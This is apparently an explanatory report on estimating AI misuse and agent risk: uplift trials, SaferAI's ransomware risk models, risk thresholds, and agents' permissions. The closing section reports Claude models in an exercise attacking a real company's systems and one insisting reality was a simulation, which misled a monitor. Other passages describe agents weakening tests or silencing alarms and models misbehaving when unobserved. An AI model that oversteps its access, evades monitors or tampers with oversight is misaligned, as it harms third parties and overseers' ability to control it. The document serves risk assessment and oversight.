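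One exception in the computer study suggests that models help most when information is hard to find. On the long virology problem, novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the advantage of using a model to find it.

The studies differ in all of these respects at once, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. A better test would randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give everyone equal time, and have each person answer written questions about a laboratory task before attempting it. Testing whether a model helps someone obtain materials and equipment or set up a workspace would need a separate study, because Hong's trial provided a fully equipped laboratory.

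### How the baseline changes the answer

Even an internet-search baseline takes some effort to set up. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so both groups of researchers had to hide these from the participants without models. Hong and colleagues also blocked email and messaging, and let people read forums but not post on them. Outside the trial, a novice could ask a friend who studies biology. For that novice, the trial's baseline is too low and may make the models look more useful than they would be.

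Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of novices can complete a task with internet search, 15% with the best models of 2023, 28% with a rival company's current model, and 30% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 20, 15 or 2 percentage points, depending on the baseline. The comparison with search shows how much the new model helps novices compared with having no AI. The comparison with the rival is closer to the marginal risk of one release, which a later section covers. Using only the rival as a baseline can hide a large cumulative increase. If ten successive releases each add 2 points, every developer can truthfully report a small uplift while novices' success rate rises by 20 points.

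A fixed baseline avoids this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses one in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with access only to "the best AI models as of 2023". On that reading, a capability still counts toward the threshold even if every competitor's model already has it.

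Testing against such a baseline is difficult. Developers retire old models, and people now have years of practice with chatbots that nobody had in 2023. None of the trials in this section gave a comparison group a 2023 model or a rival's model. An assessor who wants to use either baseline therefore has to estimate part of the answer, for example by comparing the old and new models' scores on the same capability tests. This estimate has the same weakness as other uses of benchmarks, because the difference between two models' scores may not match the difference in how well two groups of users perform.

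### Later trials of attack planning and hacking

In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a model helps people create a plan separately from how much it helps them improve one. One group planned with internet search on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Another used only search, and a third had the model from the start. In at least one field, the two effects were statistically significant and went in opposite directions.

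Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the apparent benefit to revised plans may come from the extra day. Gupta and colleagues limited the risk of a false alarm by requiring a significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring range in both comparisons. After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model further and updated its content filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

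*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a cybersecurity trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people of varying skill three chains of hacking tasks, and half of the participants had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without a model, and the estimates of how much the models helped were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with model access was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which suggests that the models mainly helped them get started.

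Safeguards also affected this trial. Half of the people with access met a refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The laboratory trial had reduced such obstacles by removing the classifiers. The models in the computer study kept their safeguards, but 89.6% of the participants who used the models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. An uplift figure therefore applies to a model with a particular set of safeguards.

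RAND published the hacking trial on May 28, 2026, and its results were out of date within a month. Participants had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions it received were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge.

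This follow-up had no human participants and little need for them, because when almost nobody completes a task by other means and an agent completes it nearly alone, uplift is close to the agent's own success rate. The user's skill then matters little, beyond the ability to install the software. For these tasks, an uplift study adds little to a capability evaluation. Uplift studies remain valuable for laboratory work, where a person still has to handle the cells. Sperisen and colleagues caution that their challenges had no active defenders and that AI may also help the people who protect real networks.

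### From participants to real attackers

Paid volunteers differ from attackers in ways that bias the results in both directions. An attacker may persist for years after a volunteer would have given up, and may be more willing to try something dangerous. But the attacker has to obtain materials without arousing suspicion, and lacks the equipped laboratory and safety training that a study provides. Nobody knows which set of differences has the larger effect.

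An average can also hide a model's effect on the people most likely to cause a catastrophe. A single successful attack may be enough, so an assessor cares about the most capable and determined people who might try. A model could do little for most novices and still help a few succeed who would otherwise have failed. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that gained more from the models and found none, but they could examine only the task of growing cells, and 153 participants is a small sample for such a search.

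Models also improve faster than researchers can run trials. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and their upper limit of 2.62 can't serve as a ceiling for the models of late 2026. The trial is more useful for showing how far strong benchmark scores can exceed what novices achieve. Repeating it with newer models would show whether that gap is closing.

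Support from a group or a state changes both terms in U. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model raises a lone novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, a small group's from 20% to 45%, and a state programme's from 90% to 92%. The group gains most because it already has a laboratory and people with practical experience, and lacks only the knowledge the model supplies. The novice lacks too many other things, and the state already employs people with that knowledge. A state could still gain a great deal from a model that replaced expertise it can't recruit.

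Anthropic therefore sets separate thresholds for people with basic technical backgrounds and for well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The laboratory trial is relevant mainly to the first threshold. None of the trials here tested a well-resourced team, so a small uplift among novices is little evidence that the model would give such a team only a small uplift.

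Uplift on a task is different from added risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. They may have converged because of the evidence or because they influenced one another, and no outbreak data exist to check their estimate that the risk would roughly double.

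## Estimating harm from attack scenarios

Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with part of an attack. To estimate the resulting harm, an assessor also needs to know how many people will attempt the attack, how often they will try, how well their targets defend themselves and how much harm each success causes. Scenario-based risk models estimate each of these and combine them, so they estimate both P and H in R(M, E).

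One of the most detailed methods comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cyberattacks. For one type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

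**R = N × A × P × D**

where N is the number of groups that attempt the attack, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. N × A × P is the expected number of successful attacks. It takes the place of the single probability in R(M, E), because a ransomware gang can succeed many times in a year.

### The same AI model in two countries

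Suppose two countries each face 100 criminal groups (all figures here are invented). Each group attempts two attacks a year, and each successful attack costs $4 million. Companies have strong defences in one country and weak defences in the other. All the groups then gain access to the same AI model.

| Defences | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Annual harm without AI | Annual harm with AI | Increase |
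|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 8% | $40m | $64m | $24m (60%) |
| Weak | 20% | 26% | $160m | $208m | $48m (30%) |

The country with strong defences has twice the relative increase in losses but half the absolute increase. An assessor who reported only percentages would make it look worse off, although the country with weak defences loses an extra $48 million a year. The percentage is still useful because it shows how quickly AI is weakening defences that used to work.

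### SaferAI's six steps

The method starts with choosing scenarios. Murray and colleagues describe each possible attack by its actor, target and method. The classifications they use include actors from hobbyists to the most capable states and allow 560 combinations, too many to model in detail. For the cyber study, they narrowed these to nine by favouring attacks that are already common and dropping those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or seemed unlikely to be affected by AI. The Frontier Model Forum also advises AI companies to write scenarios that specify an actor, a technique, the stages of the attack and its impact. SaferAI goes further by attaching numbers to the scenarios.

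One of the nine scenarios is a ransomware attack by a gang of about ten people on a company with 75 to 250 employees. The second step is to break the scenario into the formula's four factors, and then to break P down further. The gang has to get in through a flaw in a public web application, gain administrator rights, move through the network, copy confidential files and encrypt the company's data. Murray and colleagues take these stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assume that the whole attack fails if any stage fails.

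The assessors had to decide how finely to divide the attack into steps. Narrow steps are easier to match with capability tests, and they show where a defence would help most. But a list of narrow steps always omits some routes, which an expert can take into account when asked only whether the attackers will get in.

The third step is to estimate a baseline, which here means a world where attackers get no significant help from AI. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues used crime statistics, security firms' reports and past cases to arrive at these figures:

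- N is 10 gangs.
- A is 200 attempts per gang per year.
- P is 6.4%.
- D is about $0.8 million, mostly the cost of recovery. The rest is an average ransom of $550,000, counted at 30% because only about 30% of victims pay.

The result is about $102 million a year. The deployment environment affects the calculation mainly at this step, through facts about the victims. For example, the 90% chance that a gang can collect usable files is based partly on a survey which found that only 17% of small businesses encrypt their data. The 80% chance that the final encryption does serious damage is based partly on the 58% of backups that reportedly fail when companies try to restore them. A scenario set among companies with better backups would need different numbers, even if the gang and the AI were the same.

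Data for this step are poor because victims often hide attacks and criminals don't publish their failures. Recent figures for the average ransom payment ranged from about $550,000 to $2.73 million, depending on which security firm reported them.

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signals of how AI changes the baseline. SaferAI uses benchmarks because they are cheap to run and allow comparisons between AI models. Incident reports are still too scarce, and uplift trials take too long to repeat for every new model. The cyber study uses Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws for an AI to detect, exploit or repair.

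Some benchmarks are a weak match for the factors they are used to estimate. Murray and colleagues use Cybench to estimate how AI affects ransom payments, reasoning that its cryptography tasks indicate how well a gang could encrypt a victim's files. They acknowledge that ransom payments may have little to do with either of their two benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access or money.

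In the fifth step, experts estimate how AI changes each factor. They suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, then estimate what the factor would be if attackers had that model. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their reasons as a group and then estimate again in private.

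This takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario alone has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert makes 50 estimates per round. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted covered only that scenario. The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security specialists and produce estimates for all nine scenarios. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

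### How the estimates are combined

The last step is to turn these estimates into a range of possible losses, using a Bayesian network and Monte Carlo simulation.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of boxes and arrows with probabilities attached. Each box stands for something uncertain, such as whether a gang breaks in. An arrow from one box to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities in the second. Suppose that half the companies in a region have strong defences and half have weak ones, and that attacks succeed 8% of the time against strong defences and 26% of the time against weak ones, as in the invented example. An assessor can follow the arrow from defences to success and calculate that 17% of all attacks succeed. The assessor can also reason backwards from a successful attack and calculate a 76% chance that the victim had weak defences.

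In SaferAI's networks, the arrows run from benchmark scores to the factors and then to the total loss. The researchers simplified the networks to reduce the number of estimates needed. As a result, the networks can estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not how success at one stage changes the chance of success at another.

Monte Carlo simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through the calculation. A computer randomly draws a value for every factor from one expert's estimates, choosing more likely values more often, and calculates a loss. It repeats this many times with different experts, and the results form a distribution. For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI ran 100,000 draws on the language model's estimates. Because each draw uses only one expert's estimates, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high loss estimates. The distribution describes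 uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year.

### Results for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best available in October 2025, when leading models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the 2025 AI raised expected harm above the baseline, and the hypothetical model raised it considerably further. The largest increase from the 2025 AI was in the scenario of email fraud by amateurs, which the benchmarks fit badly because it depends on deceiving people.

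In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI attracting more attackers, and in others from AI raising their chance of success or the damage they did. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor at either level of AI. The language model's explanations included the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure as limits on how often a gang can attack.

The ransomware results show how wide the uncertainty is. These are the language model's estimates:

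| Quantity | AI of 2025: 5th percentile | AI of 2025: most likely | AI of 2025: 95th percentile | Hypothetical AI: most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 4 | 12 | 58 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 250 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28m | $0.70m | $1.84m | $0.76m |
| Total annual loss | $9m | $103m | $1.75bn | $196m |

The most likely loss roughly doubles between the two levels of AI, but the range for 2025 AI alone spans a factor of about 200. The chance of the first break-in could be anywhere from 18% to 93%. The $103 million in the table can't be compared directly with the $102 million baseline to judge whether AI had an effect, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided simulated distribution whose average is much higher.

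The nine human experts estimated much larger increases in ransomware losses than the language model did, and their estimates could be more than ten times as high. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of gangs were often up to 70% lower. The results for the other eight scenarios come only from the language model, so they may be too low.

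The human experts and the language model both made mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. The language model sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less, even though its instructions specified that this AI could do everything the weaker one could.

The two scenarios in which the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce harm were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The language model reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but part of the reduction probably comes from the way the method handles uncertainty. It calculates an average from the lowest, most likely and highest values as

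**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6**

Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline for a factor has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, giving an average of 23.5. If an estimator thinks AI raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a narrower range of 5 to 20, the average falls to about 12. Expected harm appears to roughly halve, even though the estimator thinks attackers have become slightly more effective. Murray and colleagues found this pattern in the language model's answers, which often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

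SaferAI also modelled attacks on small and large targets to see how much defences matter. In the models, AI noticeably increased the number of gangs attacking small companies and the number of successful attacks, but it had much less effect on attacks against large, better-defended companies. The pattern was less clear for electricity suppliers, where more capable AI drew proportionally more attackers to the large suppliers but increased successful attacks on them less than on the small ones.

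The study assumes that attackers can use all of an AI model's abilities, without safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their protection in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the 2025 figures are also out of date. The hypothetical level may be a better guide to the models of late 2026, given the Zero Energy results.

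### Searching for hazards from the AI system outwards

SaferAI's method only works on scenarios that someone has already chosen. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, put more effort into finding the scenarios. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Its methods trace how component failures could combine into an accident and estimate the probability of each sequence. A 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was the first to do this on a large scale.

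The engineers could list a reactor's pumps and valves and look up how often each one failed. An AI model has no comparable list of parts, and it can fail in ways its developers did not anticipate. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors work through the system's "aspects", which are its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances, and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, assessors consider how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. A system could help a saboteur if it knows a lot about water treatment, or give a plant operator bad advice if it knows too little. SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only deliberate attacks.

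Assessors then trace pathways from these aspects to harm in society. They work forwards from what the system can do, and backwards from a harm to the conditions that would make it possible. This gives the environment a larger role than in SaferAI's method, because a pathway can continue after the initial damage, for example from a failed water plant to the closure of a hospital.

Wisakanto and colleagues do not ask for exact probabilities, because most of these events have no history from which to calculate them. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. For likelihood, as Murray and colleagues summarise it, the framework multiplies three probabilities:

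**P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)**

When evidence is thin, broad bands reflect the uncertainty better than precise figures do, but they still leave a lot of it. If an assessor knows each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere in a range that spans a factor of 1,000. Murray and colleagues' main reservation about the search is that it can produce more pathways than anyone has time to examine.

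### Networks for setting risk thresholds

Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' thresholds are rarely so specific. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' cyber thresholds and finds that many rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. Microsoft's threshold, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with low or medium skills. The coding company Magic has a more specific threshold, which includes a tenfold drop in what it costs a malicious expert to find new software flaws. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network.

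Jackson, Raman and their co-authors propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that AI pushes a risk past an intolerable level. A regulator or company could decide in advance that crossing this level would lead to an audit or a pause in deployment. In a case study on phishing, they consider how AI affects the realism of messages, the targeting of victims, the number of attacks and the infrastructure behind them, along with the countermeasures AI offers defenders.

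Unlike SaferAI's current risk models, this kind of network can include defences as separate boxes, so an assessor can change them and recalculate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator will not tolerate a success rate above 20%. The AI model passes in the region where half the companies have strong defences, because the success rate with AI is 17%, but it fails where only a quarter do, because the rate there is 21.5%. A threshold based only on capability would give the same result in both regions.

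The assessor needs a probability for every combination of the conditions that affect an outcome, so each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number required. Five conditions require 32 probabilities, and ten require 1,024. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network also cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

The three approaches make different demands:

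| | SaferAI's method | Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Threshold networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A chosen attacker, target and method | Everything notable about the AI system | A level of risk that someone considers intolerable |
| Information needed | Crime and loss statistics, benchmark scores | Details of the system and of the institutions it could affect | Evidence on attackers and defences, and how they affect one another |
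| Main burden | Weeks of expert time for each scenario | Reviewing a very large number of pathways | Estimating probabilities for many combinations of conditions |
| Result | A range of annual losses for each scenario | Risk levels in broad bands, with reasons | The probability of crossing the threshold |
| Treatment of the environment | Mostly fixed by the choice of target | Followed along pathways into society | Included as conditions that assessors can change |

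An organisation could use these methods together, first searching broadly for the pathways that deserve attention, then using SaferAI's method to estimate losses for those with enough data. A threshold network is most useful once someone has the authority to act on its result.

### Are the estimates any good?

The September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues collects objections to these methods from a meeting of 22 experts. Its authors include developers of all three.

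The most serious objection is that nobody has validated the estimates. An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of flood records, but the worst AI-enabled attacks have not happened, and risk assessments are meant to help prevent them. Even for ordinary cybercrime, records of software flaws rarely show whether an attacker used AI. The baseline will also become harder to measure as more criminals adopt AI.

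Two of SaferAI's checks offer limited reassurance, and neither tests the estimated effect of AI. In the first, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer read the figures carefully and could spot errors of that size, but not that the other nine were right. In the second, Murray and colleagues scaled up their estimate of ransomware income to an assumed 3,000 criminals and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The baseline is therefore plausible to within an order of magnitude, if there are about 3,000 such criminals and they earn similar amounts.

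Agreement between human experts and a language model is even weaker evidence, because both could be wrong in the same way. The workshop paper also warns that using AI systems to estimate the danger of similar systems can be circular. A capable model might eventually recognise such an exercise and give misleading answers.

Uplift trials could test individual steps, and SaferAI hopes to register predictions before such trials begin. Records of real attacks could test larger claims. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, large enough for security firms to notice. If attacks rise, researchers will have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of changes in policing, defences and the ransomware market. A shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity, which Aguirre and colleagues recommend, would make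 this easier.

A second problem is that SaferAI's nine scenarios leave out some attacks, such as worms, which are programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses a separate risk model for worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which locked or destroyed data. Worms do not fit the formula R = N × A × P × D well, because a single release can reach thousands of victims and most of the harm may come from a few extreme cases. SaferAI's method relies on experts' estimates of averages, so it probably underestimates such cases.

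For this reason, workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect estimate a lower bound on risk. If the individual estimates are about right, a high total from nine scenarios is a good reason to strengthen protections, but a low total doesn't justify releasing a model, because the danger may come from a tenth scenario.

The factors also affect one another. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* pointed out that attacks might surge once they became profitable, and that defenders might respond to heavy losses by improving their security. In the invented example's well-defended country, suppose the number of groups could be 50 or 150 and their success rate 4% or 12%, with each value equally likely. The averages are 100 groups and 8%, however the two are related. If they are unrelated, the expected harm is $64 million, as before. If high success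 rates attract more groups, so that 150 always goes with 12%, the expected harm rises to $80 million. If a large number of attackers instead drives companies to improve their defences, so that 150 always goes with 4%, it falls to $48 million.

In reply, one of the post's authors agreed that treating the factors as independent is a limitation, but doubted that asking experts for a total would be better, because they might picture different attacks without realising it. Modelling every relationship is not practical. Five factors have ten pairs that could be related, and ten factors have 45, usually with little data on any of them. A sensible compromise is to model the few relationships that could change a decision, such as the one between profits and the number of attackers.

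The remaining objection is that these estimates seem more precise than they are. A figure like $102 million looks like a measurement but depends on a series of guesses. Adding detail can make this worse, because a more detailed risk model needs more guesses and may be very sensitive to some of them. Workshop participants favoured building several simple risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Two of these models might give different annual losses but both show that better backups would prevent more harm than staff training. That would be enough to decide how to spend a security budget, but not to show that risk is below a legal limit.

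The best reply to these objections is that explicit assumptions can be checked and corrected. Almost any outcome is consistent with the claim that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware, whereas a gang's seized records can disprove an estimate that a gang makes 200 attempts a year. The workshop paper recommends listing every assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence, and reviewing the list when something relevant changes, such as when a much more capable AI model is released or someone discovers a new kind of attack.

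Jackson, Raman and their co-authors describe a case that shows how such a review might work. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month. At that rate, one person would hit about 200 organisations in a year. In its baseline, SaferAI assumes that a gang of ten would attempt that many without AI. One campaign doesn't establish an average, and this criminal may have been unusually active. But the case is a reason to re-examine the estimates for both the number of attackers and the number of attempts, since a person who can do a gang's work may no longer need to join one.

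These reviews need people to carry them out, and workshop participants worried that those who build risk models and test AI systems already have too few resources to keep up with new risks. An outdated risk model could be worse than none if decision-makers trust its figures because they were carefully estimated at the time.

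## The setting in which an AI agent works

SaferAI's scenarios all begin with a person who wants to do harm. An AI agent can also cause harm that nobody intends, by making a mistake or carrying out a task in a way nobody wanted. Counts of criminals and records of ransom payments don't help assess this kind of harm, but an assessor can still inspect the setting in which the agent works to estimate which scenarios in R(M, E) are possible and how far their harm could reach. This requires an accurate list of the agent's tools, accounts and connections, which can be hard to get.

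### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out a framework for analysing the setting in which an AI agent works. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, or how advanced those capabilities would have to be. For example, they dispute whether a system would need to be able to copy itself. An operator can disconnect an agent from a machine it doesn't need without settling that question.

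The framework has three parts. The first, deployment context, combines what people use the system for with where they use it. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably do severe damage and complexity and lack of time would help the damage spread before anyone could stop it. Their initial list is critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits.

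The other two parts are affordances and permissions, as distinguished in the first section. An agent needs both in order to act as its operator intends. For example, permission to post on a social media site is useless to an agent that has no connection to the site.

The assessor asks whether the task requires each affordance and permission, and what else each would make possible. The agent should get only what the task needs, a rule security engineers call least privilege. Stix and colleagues apply it to an assistant that manages a personal inbox. The assistant doesn't need internet access to answer mail, and it can archive messages instead of deleting them, so the user can recover them. If it sees only free and busy hours on the calendar, it can't reveal a medical appointment listed there. If the user approves each email before it goes out, she can catch a confidential attachment.

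Bengio and colleagues use three similar factors: criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is how serious a failure would be in a particular use, so it corresponds to the stakes of the deployment context. Access corresponds to affordances.

An AI agent can fail because it is misaligned, meaning that its goals, and therefore its actions, differ from what people intended. Stix and colleagues call failures with any other cause, such as a software error, "pure malfunction". Limiting an agent's access helps with both, because an agent that can't reach patient records, for example, can't delete them for either reason.

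### One agent in three workplaces

Suppose three organisations buy the same AI agent. An online furniture shop uses it to answer customers' questions, an electricity company uses it to help run the grid, and an AI laboratory uses it to help train new models. Each buyer gives the agent narrow access at first and then adds to it. The table gives an invented example of a new problem that could arise at each step.

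| What the buyer adds | Furniture shop | Electricity company | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to general documents | Misstates the returns policy | Gives an engineer outdated instructions | Misdescribes an earlier experiment |
| Access to internal records | Reveals one customer's address to another | Reveals a weak point in the grid | Reveals unreleased research |
| Permission to act with a person's approval | A clerk approves a wrong refund | An operator approves a wrong disconnection | An engineer approves faulty code |
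| Permission to act alone | Pays hundreds of wrong refunds overnight | Overloads power lines within seconds | Trains a new model on corrupted data |
| Permission to change monitoring | Removes refunds from the audit list | Silences an alarm during a fault | Weakens the tests for the next model |

The last row needs particular caution in every workplace because it can hide failures from all the rows above it. Assessors also need to check affordances in combination. For example, a stranger has little to gain from the shop's agent if it can read customer records but replies only to logged-in customers about their own orders. If it can also read and send outside email, a stranger might persuade it to send other people's addresses.

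A simple formula shows why equally reliable agents can differ so much in risk:

**Expected daily harm = n × e × (1 − c) × H**

Here n is the number of actions the agent takes in a day, e is the chance that an action is a harmful error, c is the chance that someone catches the error in time, and H is the average harm from an error that nobody catches. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong, or one a day. If the shop's staff catch half of these errors and the rest cost $60 each, the expected harm is $30 a day. At the electricity company, the agent makes just as many errors, but they take effect so quickly that staff catch only a fifth. The rest cost an average of $100,000 each, so the expected harm is $80,000 a day.

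The formula suits malfunctions better than misalignment, because a misaligned agent might misbehave only when nobody is checking. The value of c for its most harmful actions would then be close to zero, and the errors staff had caught in the past would be a poor guide to that value.

### How one failure spreads

An average value of H can also hide large differences from day to day. Suppose three identical power lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts. On a mild afternoon each carries 60. If the agent wrongly disconnects one line, the other two carry 90 each and nobody loses power. On a cold evening each line carries 70, so the same mistake pushes the other two to 105. Their protective switches then disconnect them, and the city loses all 210 megawatts. An assessor who tested the mistake only in the afternoon would record it as harmless.

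The failure can then spread beyond the grid. Water pumps stop, and mobile phone masts stop working when their batteries run out, which makes it harder for engineers to coordinate repairs. Stix and colleagues recommend tracing such cascades through both ordinary equipment and other AI systems before deployment.

They also estimate the cost of a published scenario in which AI systems that manage electricity cause longer and longer blackouts. They calculate losses of roughly $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion if 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States went unmet for three months. The calculation uses the value of electricity lost in outages of 8 to 16 hours, from a study of the Texas grid, but losses per hour could be quite different over three months, as businesses adapt or run out of money. The figures also cover only H, since Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely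 the scenario is.

In the AI laboratory, a failure can spread from one model to the next. For example, the agent might introduce a flaw into the data for a new model, and the laboratory might then use that model to write safety tests for its successor. Engineers who discover the flaw a year later may have to recheck both models using records that the agents helped to produce. Because nothing visibly breaks in the meantime, the laboratory may get much less warning than the electricity company.

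### A threshold that depends on use

This is one reason why Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists "capability or usage" thresholds instead of thresholds for capability alone. Its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The systems must also be moderately capable of subterfuge and of pursuing goals on their own. A system crosses the threshold when these conditions together mean it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

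Reliance and access describe how an organisation uses a model, so the same model could be below the threshold in the furniture shop and above it in the laboratory. It could also cross the threshold without further training if the laboratory gave it more work and more passwords. A test of the model under fixed conditions would give the same result before and after these changes.

The policy requires only "moderate" capacity for subterfuge because an insider with broad access needs less skill than an outsider. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a system could affect how developers train its successors and what evidence they have about those successors' safety. The threshold may later apply in government systems too.

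The threshold is vague because Anthropic gives no figure for "highly relied on" or "extensive access", so two assessors could disagree about whether a system has crossed it. A laboratory could reduce the disagreement by tracking what share of its code is written by agents, how much of that code people review, and how many sensitive systems the agents can access.

Anthropic recommends that a developer past the threshold make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can rely heavily on the systems' limited capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people.

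### When the assumed setting is wrong

This analysis depends on knowing what the agent can reach, and a developer can get that wrong. In the four cybersecurity incidents described in the first section, Claude models in a simulated exercise turned out to have real internet access. Anyone who analysed the intended setup would have recorded almost no exposure. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and none of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack.

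Anthropic's September assessment found that Claude Opus 4.7 had treated access to a company's systems as permission to attack them. The model identified the company as real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because its systems were reachable and its name matched. When Anthropic reran parts of the attempt with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

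Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Giving it clearer signs that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion because many of their training environments are simulations. In July the company took the models' stated beliefs more or less at face value, which it now regards as a mistake. Clearer permissions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but it is less certain that they would have stopped Mythos 5.

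Anthropic also checked whether its usual safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth, which in effect gives estimates of c. A filter that screens actions in its coding agent would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. A separate monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, the figure rose to about 50%. Mythos 5's insistence that it was in a simulation had misled the monitor as well. An assessor therefore can't treat c as fixed for a given workplace, because it also depends on the model.

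Anthropic needed a very large search to find out how many such incidents had occurred. Its first scan missed a set of runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. A second search covered about 481 million records, of which Claude examined 9.2 million more closely, and found no other case of similar severity. Few power companies could investigate their own agents on that scale.

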